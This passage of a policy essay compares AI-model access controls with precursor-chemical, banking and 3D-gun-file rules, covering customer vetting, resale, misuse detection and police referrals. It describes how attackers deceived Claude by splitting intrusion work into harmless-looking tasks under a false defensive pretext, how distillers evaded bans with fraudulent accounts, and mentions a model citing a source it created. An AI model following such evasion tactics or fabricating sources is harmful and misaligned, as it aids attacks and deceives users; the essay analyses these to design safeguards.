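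The precursor rules also depend on a list of chemicals and concentration limits. The closest equivalent in the EU's AI Act is the presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). This is a poor substitute for a concentration limit, because peroxide of a given strength is as dangerous as it was ten years ago, while developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing. Ansari estimates that the training needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a dangerous capability that now takes 10²⁵ operations would take about a ninth as many in two years, so a new model could have it and fall well below the threshold.

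Dangerous training data would be hard to list because, as Williams and colleagues note, it may be impossible to separate data about biological weapons from more general biological data. A list based on tests of what each model can do would probably work better, but someone would have to keep testing new and modified models. The lack of a stable list weakens the case for duties on API access. It weakens the case for duties on downloads more, because a user can add a capability after the host has classified the model.

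### Reading orders and reading requests

An API provider can read what a customer asks for, whereas a chemical seller has to infer a buyer's intent from indirect signs, such as an unusually large order. A request for help getting malware past a particular hospital's defences reveals far more about intent than an order for peroxide does. This strengthens the case for requiring API providers to detect and report suspicious requests, although an honest security tester might send a very similar request.

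The same evidence is also much more intrusive. Ansari argues that a regime for monitoring requests would be "closer in legal architecture to communications surveillance than to financial reporting". That seems largely right, because a person's requests may reveal an illness, a legal dispute or an unpublished invention, while even a complete record of their peroxide purchases would reveal very little.

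A model host has little reason to suspect any particular user, because everyone downloads the same file, one copy is enough for any purpose, and the host does not see what users later ask the model. The exception is the rare user who reveals a plan in a comment or an access form. This difference weakens the case for a reporting duty on downloads more than any other.

### Is API access like banking?

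Ansari argues that arms control, his precedent for governing computing hardware, fits API access poorly because arms inspectors can concentrate on a few large facilities, while API access consists of "large numbers of small transactions". He finds financial monitoring a closer precedent than the other two alternatives he considers, drug-safety and aviation-safety reporting. He concludes from it that customer checks are feasible at the scale of individual transactions, that authorities should adjust reporting thresholds over time, and that countries have to coordinate because people can move money across borders to avoid controls.

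The point about volume is clearly right. Banks check a customer's identity when an account opens, not for each transaction. API providers can do the same, and to some extent the large ones already do. But the American experience shows only that banks can run such a system, not how much crime it prevents.

Volume is also less useful for detecting misuse of AI models than for detecting money laundering. Someone who launders a fortune has to move all of it, even if they split it into small payments, so a bank can learn something from the total. But a short question to a model may be more dangerous than a million words of routine code. A reporting threshold based on volume would therefore mostly catch heavy users, most of whom are presumably ordinary businesses.

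Ansari describes AI transactions as spread over many service providers, but elsewhere in the paper he describes a few sellers of frontier models facing thousands of customers. The second description seems more accurate for the most capable models. Having few sellers is an advantage for AI, because four companies could share warnings about a customer far more easily than the thousands of institutions registered to do so under American banking rules. Resellers and inference providers would make this harder because they add many more businesses to the chain.

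How much misuse could the providers stop? Ansari rates 20 technical mechanisms, such as usage limits, output filters and account tracing, and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis. He also rates how well they would work against different opponents:

- Against a user with few resources, 13 of the 20 are adequate.
- Against a moderately capable user, 6 are adequate.
- Against a user with the resources of a state, 3 are adequate.
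- Against a state that runs models on its own machines, none is adequate.

These ratings are judgements based on published research and company documentation, not tests against real attackers. A second rater independently scored the readiness of 7 of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on 5, which mildly supports the readiness ratings but does little to support the ratings against opponents. Still, the order seems plausible. It suggests that duties on API providers would mainly stop amateurs, which may be quite useful because amateurs probably gain the most from a model's help.

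### Files for 3D-printed guns

Computer files for 3D-printed guns fall between peroxide and model weights. People can copy them for free, like weights, but they have a narrow use that a legislator can describe in a sentence. If restrictions on sharing can work for any dangerous file, they should have a good chance of working for these files.

In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published the design files for a plastic pistol that people could 3D-print at home. Within days, the US State Department told it to take the files down, but Forbes reported that people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times.

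After Defense Distributed settled with the federal government in 2018, New Jersey's attorney general sent it a cease-and-desist letter. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the state also made it a crime to give files for making guns to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. Anyone who distributes the files therefore has to find out who is asking, as sellers do under the EU's ban on selling restricted explosives precursors to the public.

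Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law and lost in a federal appeals court in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on constitutional protection for computer code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show its own code was expressive.

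Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as confirming that states may regulate these files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the challengers' loss largely to technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. The Foundation's reading seems closer to what the court decided, since a challenger with better evidence about what the code expresses might still win.

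The appeals court refused to rehear the case in April, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs that it is expressive. The answer could also affect laws on sharing model weights.

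At least six states passed laws in 2026 on 3D-printed or untraceable guns, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *More States Restrict 3D-Printed Firearms*, and some of those laws restrict the files. New Jersey now forbids unlicensed people even to possess the files. According to Thubron's *Colorado bill could criminalize possessing 3D gun files, not just printing them*, a Colorado bill would have made possession a crime only if the person intended to make a prohibited item or to distribute the files for that purpose.

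*3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that California has sued websites that host gun files. Thingiverse, a popular site for sharing 3D designs, agreed in 2025 to screen uploads automatically for gun parts after Manhattan's district attorney asked it to. Such screening probably makes the files harder to find by accident, but it does little to stop sites that want to offer them.

The files are still available 13 years after the first takedown. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reported in June that people can make guns from designs they find online. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made crime guns to federal authorities in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. These figures are weak evidence about the files because they include guns made from kits and don't show how many were 3D-printed. Printers have also become cheaper and much more common. We can't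 tell from the figures how many more guns people would have printed without the restrictions.

A New York law signed in May 2026 will eventually require 3D printers sold in the state to include technology that blocks the printing of gun parts, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Critics doubt that the technology will work. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on suppliers of computing power. That might work better than it does for guns, because the largest models need far more expensive hardware than 3D printers, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars.

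Delay is also more useful for AI models than for gun files. An old pistol design still works, so postponing its release by a year achieves little. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and a delay gives defenders time to fix security flaws that a new model could find. A restriction on downloads could therefore help for a while even if the weights eventually spread.

### Which duties carry over?

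In the table below, a duty carries over if the business could perform it and doing so would make misuse noticeably harder. "Downloads" means models that anyone can download, unless the table mentions a vetted group.

| Duty | API access | Downloads | Carries over to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The provider can state the limits and repeat them during use | The host can attach a licence and warnings, but copies may circulate without them | Both |
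| Identify the customer | Useful, because the account links requests to a person | Useful only for a small, vetted group, since one leak defeats the check | API access |
| Verify the stated purpose | Useful for restricted capabilities and for modifying a model | The user can do anything with the weights, whatever purpose they gave | Neither for general use; API access for restricted capabilities |
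| Keep records | The provider can record who made each request and what it contained | The host can record who downloaded the file, which may help trace a leak from a small group | API access; downloads only for a small group |
| Refuse | The provider can refuse at sign-up, block a request or close the account later | The host can refuse a download, but the user may find a copy elsewhere | API access |
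| Report | The provider can base a report on the requests themselves | The host rarely sees anything suspicious | API access |

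## How can a provider check the customers of a model API?

Most of the duties that carry over to API access depend on the provider knowing who its customer is. If a provider closes an account opened in a false name, the same person can open another, and a report about the account gives the police little information they can use. OpenAI and Anthropic now check some of their customers roughly as a bank would, but neither runs the full checks on everyone.

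### What does a full check involve?

Suppose a six-person firm that tests hospitals' computer systems for weaknesses wants a model that will write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Providers organise their checks differently, but in a complete check the provider would verify the firm's identity, establish who controls it, screen it against sanctions lists, ask what it wants the model for, request evidence of its competence, assign it a risk tier, review its access periodically and revoke that access if necessary.

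The provider first checks the applicant's identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires the applicant to photograph an original government-issued identity document and sometimes to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital identity cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic asks for similar evidence, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, but an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images.

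A genuine passport doesn't prove that its holder can act for a firm. OpenAI may therefore ask for the firm's legal name, address, registration or tax number, and evidence that the applicant has authority to complete the check. It may compare the answers with official records. This is stricter than the usual check on a buyer of peroxide. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of requirements mentions the firm's owners, whom an American bank would have to identify. Ownership matters especially to Anthropic because it refuses to serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and a subsidiary's name and address may not reveal its parent.

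Sanctions screening compares the names from these two steps with government lists of people and organisations that the provider may not do business with. OpenAI mentions only "compliance or risk screening", which probably includes sanctions screening. The check will miss a sanctioned owner whose name isn't in the application.

The firm then explains what it wants the model for. OpenAI requires business applicants to its cybersecurity programme to attest that their answers are true and promise to report any material change. A false answer is a breach of contract. This will do little to deter a criminal, but it gives OpenAI clear grounds to end the firm's access without having to prove misuse.

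Evidence of competence is harder to fake than a stated purpose. A security firm could show contracts with hospitals, past reports, or records of flaws it has found and responsibly disclosed. A biologist could show that a university's safety committee oversees the work. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and considers whether the applicant can strengthen defences across the field. However, a talented beginner may have no such evidence.

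The provider can use this information to put the firm in a risk tier that determines which capabilities it gets. It must keep the assessment up to date, since the firm may change owners or lose control of a password. Neither company appears to publish a fixed schedule for repeating the whole check. OpenAI relies partly on customers to report changes and partly on conditions it can test continuously. Individuals in its programme had to register a physical security key by 1 October 2026, and OpenAI can withdraw their approval if they stop using one. The key protects a customer's account from thieves but doesn't prevent misuse by a customer whose intentions change.

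A provider can revoke access to correct its own mistakes as well as to punish misuse. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. In 2026 it discovered a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again. It has not explained the fault or said how many accounts it affected.

### Why not put every customer through it?

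Most customers presumably never make a request that would justify these checks. When one does, the request alone often doesn't show whether they mean harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may want to fix the flaws or may have copied the code from a company they plan to attack. Under trusted access, the provider checks the person as well as the request to try to resolve this doubt.

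A provider can therefore leave the full check until a customer wants a restricted capability. An OpenAI customer who fails verification keeps the access they already had, so a wrongful refusal harms them much less than losing the whole service would. OpenAI's current cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, had these levels of access in late November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
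| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing; the normal safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on several general models, but usually not the strongest ones |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval for this model | A newer specialised model, which they can reach only from network addresses on an agreed list |

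OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removes filters around the general model, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. The check before Red therefore matters far more than the check before Blue for the most dangerous work.

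OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measured the models' compliance more than their skill. On one difficult test of writing exploits, the general model with Blue access did better than the specialised one under the standard rules. So the Red check mostly controls which requests a model will answer, and it protects the public only as long as the general model keeps refusing. Anyone who can trick that model into answering gets much of the same help without an identity check.

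### Who gets in?

In April 2025, OpenAI began limiting some advanced models to verified organisations, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), noted that this verified the organisation and not each person using its account. This is still broadly true. Once OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, the organisation decides which employees and projects may use it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a similar arrangement. A bank with 50,000 employees therefore doesn't have to submit identity documents for each of them, but it is responsible for giving access to the right employees.

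OpenAI began piloting trusted access for cybersecurity in February 2026. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting models to verifying users. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), by September thousands of people were using Daybreak in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces.

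OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) commits the company to clear and objective criteria, applied automatically where possible, so that it does not have to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". That seems sensible, although judging whether an applicant will strengthen the field's defences still leaves plenty of discretion. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities and community banks, and hopes they will use it within six months. Small utilities may well need the help, but trying to distribute so much in that time puts OpenAI under pressure not to spend long on each application.

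Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model only to organisations it had chosen, many of them through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing. By early June 2026, more than 200 companies and governments had access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months, and that the company had not yet launched a formal programme for deciding who would get the next version. Invitations limit how many organisations can use a dangerous model, but they probably favour those that already know the provider.

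Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the next version, Mythos 5, is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and that the US government was still restricting Fable 5 itself. Since then Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. By October, customers on any paid plan could apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had three levels of access covering Mythos and Anthropic's less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. The newer *Claude Mythos 5.2* is still available only to vetted organisations.

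Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to see more of what vetted customers do. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let Anthropic keep their data, and a business that normally had nothing stored could set up a separate workspace for this work. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models for customers who want no data kept. Seeing more partly makes up for errors in the initial check, because the provider can compare what a customer does with what the customer said it would do.

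Anthropic's checks outside these programmes are lighter. TechRadar reported that the company introduced them in April 2026. They apply in a few cases, such as when a user seeks access to certain capabilities or during routine account checks, so many users never encounter one.

There is very little public evidence on how well these checks work. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved customers later misuse their access, or how many people have each level of access. The most useful evidence would come from tests like the test orders for dangerous DNA. With OpenAI's permission, researchers could apply to Daybreak as an invented security firm with a plausible website and see how far they get.

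Outsiders also can't tell how often honest people fail identity checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer from Taiwan reports that a Chinese-language identity card didn't match an English-language account and that the system then refused a second attempt with a passport. This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff cannot override a verification result, and it offers retries or appeals only in some cases. Anthropic invites people who have used up their attempts to contact it, and it can look at their records when it reviews an appeal. Human review seems worth the expense when someone's job depends on access, although fraudsters can also try to persuade the reviewer.

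### Trusted access in biology

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, it is open by invitation only, and vetted researchers can ask for weaker biology safeguards. For everyone else, Fable 5.1 may pass a biology question to another model, Opus 5. Two runs of the same work could therefore involve different models, which makes it harder for scientists to reproduce a result. IntuitionLabs recommends recording each switch. There appear to be no public figures on how many researchers Anthropic has admitted.

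Checking competence should be easier in biology than in cybersecurity. Most people who need help with dangerous pathogens work at institutions with laboratories, safety officers and publication records, whereas a good security researcher may be a teenager working from home. But an employee of a real institution can still have bad intentions, so the provider would also need to know that someone there supervises the project.

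Academic groups build specialised biology models too, and they often publish the weights, so they have no ongoing relationship with users through which to check them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, worked with university scientists on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, and released its weights in 2025. The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This limits the model for all users, including vaccine researchers, but nobody has to judge which users are trustworthy. To offer the missing capability only to vetted colleagues, a group would have to run the model as a service, and many laboratories have neither the money nor the staff for that.

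### Who are the customer's customers?

OpenAI acknowledges that it may know less about who is making a request, and why, when the request comes through another company's platform. Checking the passport of the platform's director would not provide much of this missing information.

Suppose a reseller passes every check and opens an account with a model provider. One of the reseller's customers runs an app that helps people write software. The app has 8,000 users, who signed up with only an email address. One user starts asking for help breaking into a hospital's network. The provider can read the requests, but it has only the reseller's name.

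If the provider had to check all 8,000 users, it could apply one standard and notice when the same person used several apps. But it has no contract with these users, nearly all of whom want help with ordinary code. Many would probably leave rather than photograph their passports. The reseller would also have to reveal its customers to a company that might compete for them.

A provider can reduce the burden by checking only users who want a restricted capability. If 40 of the 8,000 want one, it runs 40 checks. Anthropic already works this way with some outside platforms. The platform gives the user an enrolment link, and the user applies directly to Anthropic. Someone who uses Claude through Microsoft's cloud can link that account to a free Anthropic account and apply there. OpenAI also insists on approving Daybreak customers itself when they use its models through Amazon Bedrock.

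If the reseller had to check its own customers instead, it would start with the company that makes the app. The 8,000 users aren't the reseller's customers either, so it would have to make the app company check them. Both businesses are closer to the user than the provider is, and the app company could notice, for example, that someone had opened ten accounts from the same device. But both earn money from every request, as opioid wholesalers did from every shipment, and a tiny app company may have nobody who knows how to judge a suspicious customer. If one reseller turns a user away, the user can also try another.

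In a third arrangement, the provider sets the rules by contract and audits the reseller. The contract could require the reseller to keep records, impose the same terms on the app company, and attach a stable code to each user's requests. The code need not reveal the user's name. When the hospital requests appear, the provider can block that one code and ask the reseller who is behind it, without interrupting the other 7,999 people.

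Audits are good at finding careless resellers. If the app company had failed to check 2% of its users properly, an auditor who examined 100 random records would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of those users. The auditor would have only a 1.25% chance of picking the one user who is attacking the hospital. Audits therefore make resellers' checks more reliable but can't replace them. A dishonest reseller could also invent its records, so the auditor would need to contact some of the users or compare the records with payments.

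For ordinary capabilities, a contract with audits and user codes seems the best of the three. It lets the provider remove one user without collecting thousands of passports. For restricted capabilities, the provider should either check final users itself or forbid resale, because a single failure could do much more damage.

OpenAI mostly forbids resale. Daybreak customers may not sell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. The exceptions are approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, which may either build the model into a product with narrowly defined functions or have their own trained staff operate it for a customer. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps the access and gives the customer only the results.

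The partner then acts as the chaperone in Kraakman's sense, because it can see what the customer wants and decide what to hand over. This works well for a hospital that wants to know where its systems are weak but doesn't need the model itself. An attacker could use a list of security flaws, so the partner still has to check that the customer owns the system or has permission to test it.

### What did 24,000 fraudulent accounts show?

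A ban on resale works only if the provider notices people breaking it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy some of Claude's abilities. They did this by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model, but Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude and does not sell Claude in China.

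The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly bought access from resale services that spread the traffic over many accounts, some directly with Anthropic and some on cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

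Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It has not released the data that outsiders would need to test its claims. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, although OpenAI is also a competitor.

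If the figures are right, the average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so a limit on each account's usage would have caught little. Anthropic looked across accounts and found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of very similar requests. It also compared network addresses and heard from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's copying while it was still going on.

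The episode shows that Anthropic's sign-up checks at the time did not stop people from opening accounts in bulk, and that fraudsters look for the easiest way in. They most often exploited accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. A programme that gives researchers special treatment therefore needs stronger checks than an ordinary account, even if it is meant to make honest people's work easier.

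But Anthropic introduced passport checks two months later, so this was not a test of them, and it hasn't revealed what evidence the fraudulent accounts had provided. A rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one account or organisation, would make such a network considerably more expensive. To verify 20,000 accounts, a resale service would need to borrow, buy or forge documents for 20,000 people. Some services would probably manage it, though perhaps not at a price their customers would pay.

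Identity checks are less effective against someone who needs only one account. The accused companies wanted millions of answers, but a person planning a single attack might need only a few dozen and could open the account with their own passport. The check may deter some of these people, and it gives the police a name afterwards. To stop the rest before they attack, the provider has to notice something wrong in their stated purpose or their requests.

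## What should count as suspicious use, and who should be told?

An identity check can give the police a name only if somebody contacts them, and for now providers mostly decide for themselves whether to do so. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has outlined a scheme in which AI companies would watch for dangerous uses and file suspicious-activity reports, and notes that no such scheme exists. Anyone designing one has to decide what a provider should treat as suspicious and how sure it should be before reporting a customer.

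### Three kinds of report

AI companies already publish a good deal about misuse and accidents, but these documents differ from the reports that banks and chemical sellers make.

- A customer report tells an authority about a particular person or company whose conduct seems suspicious. It is confidential and lets someone investigate.
- A model-failure report describes something a model did wrong, often with no customer involved. OpenAI released six in September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model created its own source on the internet and then cited it. Some laws now require reports of this kind.
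- A threat bulletin describes how a group misused a model, so that other companies can look for the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes a cluster of banned accounts that had promoted a supposed Israel-based think tank while hiding their Russian origins.

A company can be open about its models' failures and attackers' methods without telling the police about a dangerous customer. A duty modelled on the precursor rules would mainly require reports about customers, although threat bulletins could improve those reports.

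### How does a provider become suspicious?

Large providers tend to review suspicious use in stages. A classifier flags a conversation, other software may look for connected accounts, and a person then reads enough to decide what to do. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described part of this process in a letter to Canadian ministers. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether a user has broken the company's rules, which can lead to a ban, and whether to tell the police, which has a much higher threshold.

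If a provider knows what misuse of its service would look like, it can search for it directly. Javadi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition customer who keeps searching for one person in pictures from many places and may be tracking that person. For risks nobody has foreseen, the provider can look for customers whose use differs from their own past use or from that of other customers. Neither signal proves misuse. A sudden change, for example, may only mean that the customer has started a new project.

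A careful attacker may reveal very little in any single request. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into computer systems. They split this work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Nobody could check that story, because the attackers told it to the model and not to Anthropic's staff.

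Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it worked out the extent of the activity, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, so the response came too late for some victims. Anthropic published its account two months later. Security researchers criticised it for leaving out technical details, such as network addresses, that would have helped other organisations search their own systems for the same attackers.

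An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, shows a similar delay. A criminal had used Claude in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, built a new classifier for that kind of misuse and gave technical details to the authorities.

These reports show that providers can detect serious misuse and sometimes voluntarily tell the authorities. The reports are much weaker evidence of how often detection works, because companies can only describe the attackers they caught, and they choose which cases to publish.

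Referrals about individuals can also work as intended. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT how he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI's systems flagged him, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in the German newspaper Bild. An employee reviewed the conversation and OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her. The case was relatively easy because he had said whom he wanted to hurt and what he would do.

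### Why didn't OpenAI call the police before Tumbler Ridge?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system had flagged the account for furthering violent activities, and staff had considered referring it to the police. They decided against it because they saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", the company's threshold for a referral, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

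The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen staff debated the account at the time. Some of them urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities, had blocked account* says the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. OpenAI then found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

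OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Both are good reasons not to report every violent conversation, since novelists and frightened people also write about violence. They are less convincing when a human reviewer considered an account alarming enough to ban.

The parties still dispute who made the decision. Lawsuits filed by early September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September, according to Bruno (2026) in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*. No court has ruled on these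 claims. If the allegation is true, the main problem was that people concerned with the company's image had the last word, whereas if OpenAI's account is right, it was the threshold.

We also don't know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, and they already knew the attacker from earlier contacts over her mental health. The gaming platform Roblox had banned her too, over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and she had posted elsewhere about her interest in mass killers. Each company saw only part of this record, much as each opioid wholesaler saw only its own orders, while the police could have combined the information. However, many people with a similar record may never hurt anyone. To judge the threshold fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for violent content without a referral, and what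 their owners went on to do.

### What did OpenAI and Canada change?

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary explained that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

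The letter gives the start of this work only as "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date the criteria changed. The date matters because a company that lowers its threshold probably has old cases that would now qualify. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced in March that OpenAI would review such cases and report any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting and pressure over Tumbler*).

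OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It gave no baseline either, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then one every six months (TecnoAndroid, *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*).

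In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill covering social media and AI chatbots. Section 17 of the bill (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's old one because the risk need not be imminent.

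But the guidelines would only be advice. The bill's firm requirements are about disclosure. Each chatbot company would have to tell the commission what criteria it uses for police referrals, "if any", how many it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It would publish this information, except for the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* concludes that the bill requires companies to be open about their reporting policies, but not to report. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. A company could therefore comply with these provisions while looking for very little and reporting nobody, although the public would be able to see that it had made no reports.

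The bill is also a poor fit for most businesses that distribute dangerous models. It defines a chatbot service as one that the public can reach through a website or application and could use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the Canadian law firm Osler expects general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to meet most of this definition, and tools restricted to a company's own staff to fall outside it. Plain API access, where the customer builds the application, may well fall outside it too. Because the guidelines concern death and serious injury, they would not cover someone who used a model to steal a hospital's records.

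Canada is unlikely to have the guidelines soon. According to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting, faces*, officials said in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. That would mean late 2028. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December 2026, when the responsible minister said he was open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*.

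### How many false alarms would there be?

The case for reporting more depends on how many harmless people a provider would report along with the dangerous ones. That number depends on the detector's accuracy and, even more, on how rare dangerous customers are. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a detector that checks each account once, catches 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones.

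| | All customers | Vetted customers with restricted capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 million | 50,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Honest accounts flagged | About 100,000 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 7 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A larger share of its alerts are correct among vetted customers only because one in 5,000 of them is malicious, compared with one in a million of all customers. Malicious customers are more common in the vetted group because people who want a dangerous capability have a reason to apply for it, and some will get through vetting. If vetting worked so well that the vetted group was as honest as the general public, the group would probably contain no malicious customers, and the roughly 50 alerts would all be false. Even then, a provider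 could investigate each alert properly.

Sending the police every alert about members of the general public would be useless, because it would expose about 100,000 innocent people to suspicion and make the 90 reports that mattered hard to find. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert who supports the Canadian bill, also warns that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

Human review would greatly reduce the number of reports sent to the police. If each alert took ten minutes, about ten full-time reviewers could check all 100,000 in a year. Suppose they cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the true ones. The police would then get about 1,000 reports on innocent people and 72 on dangerous ones, so about one report in 15 would be useful. That might be acceptable for a threat to many lives, but it would still mean a lot of unjustified police visits, and the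 reviewers would have to read about 100,000 innocent people's conversations.

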